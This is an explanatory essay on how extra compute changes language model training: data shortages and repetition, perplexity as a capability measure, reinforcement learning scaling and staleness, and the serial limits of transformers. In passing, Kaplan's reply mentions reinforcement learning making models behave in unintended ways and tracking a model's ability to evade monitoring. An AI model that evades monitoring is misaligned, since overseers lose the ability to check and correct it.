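The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that parameters and tokens should still grow roughly together, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality.

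A forecaster can treat the balanced run as the upper limit on how much a given amount of compute can reduce the loss. If a company uses part of a hardware gain to make its model cheaper, its loss will fall by less than the formula predicts for the balanced run.

### When there is no more text

All but one of the larger runs need more text than the original. A developer can find 4.4 trillion tokens of general web text, since Llama 3 used more than three times as many. But a future balanced run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need roughly all the public text people have written, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens. Text in a small language or a specialised field would run out much sooner.

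If the data can't grow, a larger model can't remove the data term, so the example's loss would stay at least 0.075 above E however many chips the developer bought.

The obvious remedy is to go through the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with about 400 training runs, models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens. Up to four passes through the data were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass helped less, and by about 40 passes further repetition was worthless. They described this with a formula for the effective amount of data:

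effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. When R is small, the expression is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. When R is very large, the expression approaches 16.4 × U, and more passes add almost nothing.

If the example had only its original 1.4 trillion tokens, the tenfold run could go through them 3.16 times, which makes R 2.16. The 4.4 trillion tokens would count as 4.2 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data, so the 221 billion parameters would count as about 194 billion. With both figures, the corrected loss formula gives a reducible loss of 0.107, compared with 0.104 for new text. Using the whole increase for parameters would give 0.121 after the same discount. The calculation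 mixes constants from two sets of experiments, so the third decimal place means little, but repeating the data is clearly a better use of the chips than only adding parameters.

A shortage of data would therefore hardly affect the gain from one tenfold increase in compute. After a second tenfold increase, the model would have to train on the same 1.4 trillion tokens ten times, and the reducible loss would be 0.081, compared with 0.069 if all the text were new.

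In 2025, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* what a developer should do with a fixed dataset if chips were free. They used 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it began to memorise its training text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting was 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the model grew.

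They gained more by training several models separately on the same data and averaging their predictions, a method called an ensemble. Different models make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. They estimated that combining repetition, regularisation, larger models and ensembles with unlimited compute could match the loss their baseline would reach with 5.17 times as much data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token, but a single model one eighth of the size, trained on the ensemble's predictions, could keep 83% of its benefit. The gains also carried over to standard benchmarks, with a 9% improvement.

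The NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that began in 2026, lets entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with as much compute as they like. Within weeks, an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched a standard baseline trained on about a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The entrants relied on many passes over the data, heavy regularisation and ensembles.

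Ensembles are especially relevant to a developer with more chips than one training run can use well. The members don't have to exchange gradients, so the developer can train ten on ten separate clusters in the time it takes to train one. This avoids the limits on batch size and communication that apply to a single large run.

But these experiments were tiny. The Slowrun dataset is 14,000 times smaller than the example's, and nobody has published a comparable test with trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the fivefold gain would persist with more data. If it did, the example's data term would fall from 0.075 to 0.041 without any new text. That drop of 0.034 is equal to nearly two thirds of the total improvement from the tenfold run. Limited data would still slow progress, but chips could make up for much of the shortage, though at a far higher price per unit of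 loss reduction than new text.

### How loss relates to task scores

A fall of 0.053 in loss is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show where the model improved. Most of any text is either easy or impossible to predict, and for many tokens the improvement is trivial. It may be concentrated in the few places where a correct prediction requires a fact or a step of reasoning.

Before training the largest Llama 3 model, Meta's researchers used loss to predict its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They first used small models to relate compute to the loss on the correct answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to the share of questions a model answered correctly. The prediction extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute and only slightly underestimated the final score.

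The S shape means that the same fall in loss can raise a test score a lot or hardly at all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes, all trained on the same mixture of text. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On some harder tests, including school mathematics problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value, and then scores began to rise. The tenfold run would therefore produce a large gain for a model whose loss is just above such a threshold, but hardly any for one that already answers nearly all the questions correctly.

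This is good evidence that a model's loss largely predicts its ability when the data, tokenizer and later training stay the same, but developers change all three between generations.

### OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued more broadly that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The example's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. The tenfold run would lower the perplexity to 6.8.

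Pachocki also published the log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, of 13 OpenAI base models. These are models that have finished pretraining (the text prediction described so far) but have had no further training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. All these losses are much lower than the example's because OpenAI measured them on its own program code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.

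The losses have also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The new rate is based on less than a year of models.

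OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether larger clusters caused the drop in loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. He also points out that companies can gain from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data, and a larger share of code would lower the loss on a test made of code.

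Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that compute explains only part of recent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. He added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. His comments are a reason to doubt outsiders' guesses of around 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, although Mythos could be an exception.

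The measurements have problems too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same text into fewer of them, but each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

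The chart also shows that models can improve greatly with little change in loss. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to training after pretraining and to the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

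### Kaplan's reply

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws with McCandlish, replied for Anthropic four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

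Most importantly here, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores Kaplan used, which combine many tests of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figures for GPT-4o and o3.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
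|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than the other three | 137 |

The table supports both sides. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points more, so better pretraining produced a more capable model. But o3 gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

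Kaplan's other two objections apply if regulators or rivals hold companies to a loss figure. Companies could then change their training in ways that raise the measured loss without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers did not intend. Neither objection is a reason for a company that wants accurate forecasts to distrust loss internally. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

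Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined how much reasoning models with downloadable parameters improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He estimated that if the base model's perplexity stayed the same, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would rise 52% as fast as the best such models' scores rose overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

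If it does, lower loss accounts for about half of the improvement from one generation to the next. The 0.053 from the tenfold run would then be a forecast of only that half. The same chips could also add to the other half if they were used for reinforcement learning.

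## Judge reinforcement learning separately

Extra chips speed up reinforcement learning less predictably than pretraining, because the model first has to generate its own training material one token at a time. Pretraining text already exists, so the chips can work on a whole batch of it at once.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Each update of the parameters has three stages:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, usually with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.
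2. A program scores each attempt, e.g. by comparing the answer with the correct one or by running tests on the code. The score is called the reward.
3. The training program changes the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

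advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Chips can therefore run at full capacity on problems that are too easy or too hard to improve the model.

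### The longest attempt sets the pace

Reinforcement learning uses most of its hardware to write attempts. The runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 80 GPUs, 64 to write attempts and 16 to update the parameters. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they can't start an attempt's next token until the current one is finished. A single attempt needs very little arithmetic for each read, so engineers run many attempts side by side.

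This keeps the chips busy but doesn't make any one attempt faster. Suppose the longest attempt in every batch takes 30 minutes, for example 90,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. If each update waits for the whole batch, there can be at most 48 updates a day, however many chips the developer adds. At that rate, the 350,000 steps of the pretraining example would take 20 years. Reinforcement learning needs far fewer updates, but even the 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take five months. (Their attempts were much shorter than 30 minutes' worth of text.)

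The wait also wastes capacity. If the average attempt takes 5 minutes and each has its own share of the chips, the average share is idle for 25 of the 30 minutes. Giving the slow attempts more chips helps only a little. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 110-billion-parameter model takes only 2.3 times as long per token to write 32 attempts at once as to write one. Spreading those attempts over 32 times as many chips would therefore make them at most 2.3 times as fast. Chips with faster memory would shorten every attempt, so the speed of each chip matters more than the number of chips for this part of training.

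A developer could stop long attempts early. Khatri and colleagues did this, usually after about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. When they raised the total length allowed from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Shorter attempts allow more updates per day but make the finished model somewhat worse.

### How many attempts an update can use

If the number of updates per day is fixed, extra chips can shorten a run only by making each update more effective, so the run needs fewer updates. How much this helps depends on the critical batch size, as in pretraining.

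Early results from games were encouraging for parallel training. McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes of 400 to 8,000 frames for simple Atari games, about 3 million for a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and at least 10 million for the full game. The number of updates the Dota agents needed did not grow nearly as much as the batch size, so the researchers inferred that much of the extra compute for harder tasks could run in parallel. However, their Atari agents each played only five frames between updates, whereas a language model usually gets its reward at the end of an attempt. The games are therefore a guide to the size of a batch but not to how long it takes to collect.

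Li and colleagues at Tencent tested batch size by training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the number of updates and the time needed to reach about 77% on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every run used the same hardware.

| Problems per update | Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
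|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

As the batch grew from 128 to 1,024 problems, each doubling halved the number of updates and left the total number of attempts unchanged. Batches above 1,024 needed 60% more attempts. The best run took 29% less time than the one with 128 problems, but it saved that time by using the same chips more fully, since writing twice as many attempts at once takes less than twice as long.

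A developer with more chips could gain much more. An update on 128 problems took about 6 minutes. If eight times the hardware could handle 1,024 problems in the same time, the run would take an hour and a half instead of 12 hours. But the learning rate has to change with the batch size. When the team doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts and the run took 42% longer.

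Li and colleagues define the critical batch size as the smallest batch that needs at most twice as many updates as the best batch tested. This matches the doubling definition of McCandlish and colleagues if their formula holds and the test includes very large batches. By this rule, the threshold in the table is 2,048 problems, or 16,384 attempts, because that batch took 12 updates and the largest, 4,096 problems, took 6. The figure is rough because the team checked scores only at intervals, and because a still larger batch might have needed fewer than 6 updates, which would raise the threshold.

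These runs were also very short and used a model that was already good at mathematics. The useful batch size may be larger in longer runs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best batch size follows a power law in training compute, so a developer with a larger budget can probably divide each update among more chips.

### Updating without waiting

Asynchronous training avoids the wait for the longest attempt. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the parameters with the attempts that are finished. Attempts then become stale, as gradients do in asynchronous pretraining, and the update has to correct for the difference between the model that generated them and the current one.

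The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the older one gave it 0.1, the token counts double. The weight for a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' ratios. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000, so one attempt could dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the weights, but *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that capping each attempt's weight separately leaves a bias that a larger group of attempts doesn't remove.

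*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that attempts can become stale both while the model writes them and while they wait in a queue. Long attempts are especially prone to this because the parameters change more often while the model is writing them. If hard problems take the most reasoning, the model's data is least reliable on the problems where it has the most to learn. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that updates become more brittle as staleness grows, which can destabilise the later part of a run.

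Allowing stale attempts also raises the limit on how many updates can happen in a day. If attempts may be no more than 16 updates old, at most 16 updates can happen during the 30 minutes the longest attempt takes. That allows 768 updates a day instead of 48, provided there are enough chips to generate the attempts.

The table compares the effects on speed and on the finished model. *GAC* (2026) tests a method called gradient alignment control on seven sets of reasoning problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* tests a filter that rejects some of the stalest attempts.

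| Study | What it compares | Speed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Continuous generation, with attempts up to 8 updates old, against generation in separate batches | Needs less compute to approach its best score | About the same, perhaps slightly higher |
| *GAC* | Attempts 16 updates old against no staleness, for an 8-billion-parameter model | Up to 768 updates a day in the 30-minute example, instead of 48 | 53.7% against 53.8% |
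| *GAC* | Other asynchronous methods at the same staleness | Same limit | 4 to 5 points lower |
| *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* | Filtered against unfiltered asynchronous training | Keeps most of the time saved | Higher |

The 768 is an upper limit, not a measured speedup, but the scores show that stale attempts need not make the model worse. The method matters a great deal, though. When attempts were 32 updates old, ordinary GRPO collapsed while gradient alignment control stayed stable. Khatri and colleagues got their best results with a limit of 8, so a developer can't count on being able to use older and older attempts as attempts get longer.

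### What more compute buys

For pretraining, a scaling law predicts loss. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues predict the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so they use an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

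Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second, with a ceiling of about 0.645 and B of about 1.7. With that B, a run with a tenth of C_mid gets 2% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute brings it to 50%, and another factor of ten to 98%. The next tenfold increase can add only the remaining 2%. Whether a faster cluster improves the model therefore depends heavily on how far along the curve the developer already is. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes the practical aim as getting the last few percentage points from 10 to 100 times as many attempts.

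The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it with larger batches, longer attempts and a larger model. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In an early version of their method, using 32-bit arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Of these changes, larger batches are the most relevant to parallel hardware, because developers can use more chips to produce them without waiting longer. Models trained with small batches looked better at first, but their scores on outside tests stopped improving even while their scores on problems like the training ones kept rising.

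Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and were strongest when the models got the most reinforcement learning. A developer who takes chips away from pretraining may therefore end up with a weaker model after reinforcement learning.

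Gains on the training tasks don't always carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A forecast based only on mathematics scores could therefore overstate how much a general-purpose model will improve. Often a model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer when it had 1,024 attempts, because it had settled on fewer ways of approaching a problem. There were exceptions, such as BoxNet, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded. One model's first-attempt score on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

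### Ord's argument that returns are poor

The best-known case against relying on reinforcement learning is Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models to compare using compute for more training with using it for longer reasoning when the model answers a question.

OpenAI's o1 went from roughly 20% to 80% on AIME when it used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI trained it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Both scores rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the line for training is about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much training. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score similarly rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training, which is about 15 points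 for each tenfold increase, or 5 for each doubling.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more pretraining improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more compute when it answers. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

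Companies could afford such poor returns while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total training cost. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises that total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more such jumps before further increases became too expensive. Most further progress would then have to come from longer reasoning, which the company pays for every time someone uses the model.

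### Replies and later evidence

In the online discussion of the essay *How well does RL scale* (2025), one reader objected that training and longer reasoning are not interchangeable, because a weak model eventually stops improving however long it reasons, and reinforcement learning raises the level at which it stops. Ord agreed that training lets models make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, but answered that the company still has to pay for the extra tokens. The objection leaves his point about running costs intact but weakens his exchange rate, because there may be no amount of extra reasoning that lets the older model match the newer one.

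Ord had linked the slow progress to how little a model learns from each attempt, since a single reward at the end carries much less information than the thousands of tokens in a text. Another reader pointed out a gap in this explanation, and Ord agreed. If reinforcement learning were less informative by a constant factor, its line on the chart would move sideways without becoming less steep.

The two then worked out a better explanation from the growing length of attempts. In DeepSeek's R1 project, attempts grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the updates. That alone would halve the slope of the line. It would also make it harder to save time with more chips, because there would be ten times as many updates and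 each would have to wait for much longer attempts. The reader guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, not a million, and thought developers could improve the returns by limiting length and collecting better problems.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's argument but notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. The limited data is the more serious objection for a forecaster, because Ord's slope comes mainly from one company's results on one kind of mathematics test, and Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training method.

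Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests. His claim counters the concern that the trend is limited to mathematics, though he has an obvious interest in optimism. It is consistent with Ord, whose lines are also straight on a logarithmic scale. They disagree about how much each tenfold increase raises scores, and Amodei gave no figure for this.

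The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining. This fits the nearly equal pretraining losses that Kaplan cited for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. But those gains came in the early period that Ord described, when reinforcement learning took little compute. Progress in 2026 is a less clear test of his forecast, because OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall faster that year.

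For a developer with ten times the chips, a gain of 15 points on a hard test is a reasonable first guess if the model is in the middle of its curve and the extra chips can be kept busy. Near the ceiling, the gain could be close to zero unless the developer also uses a larger model, longer attempts or new problems. If long attempts already limit the number of updates, any gain from the extra chips must come from larger batches, and the Tencent results suggest that increasing the batch size stops being worthwhile at around 10,000 attempts per update.

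## Ask what models give up to be trainable in parallel

Pretraining avoids the token-by-token wait of reinforcement learning partly because almost all current language models are transformers, which can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Earlier language models had to process them one after another. Removing that constraint let developers use far more hardware, but it may also limit what a model can compute.

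### How transformers removed the wait

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it with every token:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the token at position t and h(t) is the state after the network has read it. The network can't compute h(100) before h(99), and the backward pass must also go one position at a time, in reverse order. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the passage.

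A transformer has no running state. Each layer uses attention, which compares every token with the tokens before it and takes a weighted average of the information they hold. The whole passage is available during training, so a layer can do this for all positions at once. A mask hides later tokens so the model can't copy the answer, and a code added to each token marks its position.

In the example run, a batch of 4 million tokens holds about 1,000 passages of 4,096 tokens. A recurrent layer could work on only one token from each passage at a time, or about 1,000 tokens in total. A transformer layer can work on all 4 million at once, but the number of comparisons it makes between tokens grows with the square of the passage length.

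*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The table compares the transformer with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system at the time. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| Model | BLEU, English to German | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
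| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model beat the GNMT ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. The compute figures are training time multiplied by an estimate of each GPU's speed, so they include any time the chips spent waiting. Some of the transformer's advantage therefore came from keeping the chips busy. Better learning probably contributed too, because attention connects any two words directly, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve the information through every update between them.

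Here faster training did produce better models, because researchers chose a design that suited the hardware. The same choice later let developers spread training over thousands of chips.

### A limit on dependent steps

Transformers train quickly because few of their calculations have to be done one after another. For the same reason, they can't do many calculations that each need the previous one's result in one pass.

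*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves this for transformers with "log precision", meaning that the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A circuit of simple logic gates can reproduce anything such a transformer does in one pass. A longer input needs more gates, but the circuit's depth stays the same. Depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output, so it counts the calculations that must follow one another. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

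In plain terms, an 80-layer transformer does 80 layer calculations in a row, whether a question needs ten dependent steps or ten thousand.

Following a chain of swaps is a simple example. Five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps the cups in two positions at a time.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
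| Positions 3 and 5 | A C E D B |

The sequence of swaps matters, since the same four in reverse give A E B D C. A recurrent network can keep the current order in its state and update it after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps.

A transformer can process more than one swap per layer. It can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. That takes 2 rounds for 4 swaps and 10 rounds for 1,024. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the chain, so a long enough chain needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. Nobody knows a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds.

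No one knows whether such a method could exist. Following swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, in which the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers fail on long chains only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Most experts believe they do, but *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as long open. Other limits in Merrill and Sabharwal's paper need other assumptions. For example, transformers can't solve every system of linear equations exactly if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps.

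Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this speculative and add that the limits might even help a model learn by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, needs more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. If this is right, a cluster with ten times the chips would help less with these problems than its throughput suggests.

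They call a problem inherently serial if solving it with a reasonable number of processors must take a number of dependent steps that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Tracking the swaps isn't inherently serial, because merging them in pairs takes too few rounds. A hard sudoku illustrates the idea because each blank depends on others, whereas many blanks in an easy one can be filled independently.

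Liu and colleagues' clearest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's value in the next row from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut to row 1,000 would also be a shortcut for every program. Colliding billiard balls can imitate a computer too, so they consider predicting exactly how bodies move to be inherently serial. They extend the argument to video, where a model that has lost track of a hidden object has to replay what happened to it. Their other examples are long sequences of decisions and mathematics questions in which each result feeds into the next.

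The experiments they cite come from other researchers. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On Humanoid, a simulated movement task, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units.

These results are good evidence that dependent steps are useful, but they don't show that the problems are inherently serial. Voting also fails when most of the attempts miss the answer. Both Humanoid networks have a small, fixed depth, so they are in the same class under the theory.

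Working in steps doesn't always add serial computation, either. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from noise and remove it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step uses a network limited to TC⁰, and the output has a fixed size, the model can't solve a problem outside TC⁰ however many steps it takes. In practice, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps.

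### Why the limit may matter less in practice

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers only a single pass through the network. Current models go beyond this whenever they reason in writing, because they read their own earlier output. For the cups, the model can write down the order after every swap. It can then work out each new line from the previous line and one more swap, which a fixed number of layers can easily do. Liu and colleagues agree that written reasoning adds serial computation, and they regard its success as support for their hypothesis.

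The model then does the serial work when it answers. Writing out a thousand orderings of five letters takes about 5,000 tokens, or 100 seconds at 50 tokens per second. More chips would hardly shorten that, just as they would hardly shorten a single attempt in reinforcement learning.

Many useful tasks may not need long chains of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues concede that their argument applies to the hardest cases of each problem, and that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice or approximate them closely enough. A weather forecast is useful without the exact position of every molecule. A school mathematics problem usually has only a few such steps, though an artificial one could have thousands.

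The limit may also matter only for inputs longer than those used in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their result applies only to large enough inputs. Merging a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds. If each round needed four layers, an 80-layer transformer could in principle track all million swaps in one pass.

But training may not find such a solution. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. The transformer was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while two recurrent networks scored 100%. Parity is in TC⁰, so the general limit on transformers can't explain this failure. A developer should therefore test whether a model has learned a long calculation rather than infer it from the number of layers.

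### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

A recurrent network doesn't have to be slow to train if its update is linear, meaning that the new state is the old one multiplied by a matrix A plus a term b, both of which may depend on the token. Two such updates combine into one:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

In a method called a parallel scan, the chips can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as with the swaps, and process 4,096 tokens in about 12 rounds. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two widely used linear designs, both train in parallel.

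A nonlinear update has no such rule for merging. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate that for inputs of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, linear networks need circuits only about three times as deep as transformers do, while nonlinear networks with log precision probably need circuits 16 to 20 times as deep. But nonlinear networks can solve harder problems, and in the researchers' tests only they did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Some linear designs, such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can in theory follow the swaps, so a developer can get back some of what transformers give up and still train in parallel.

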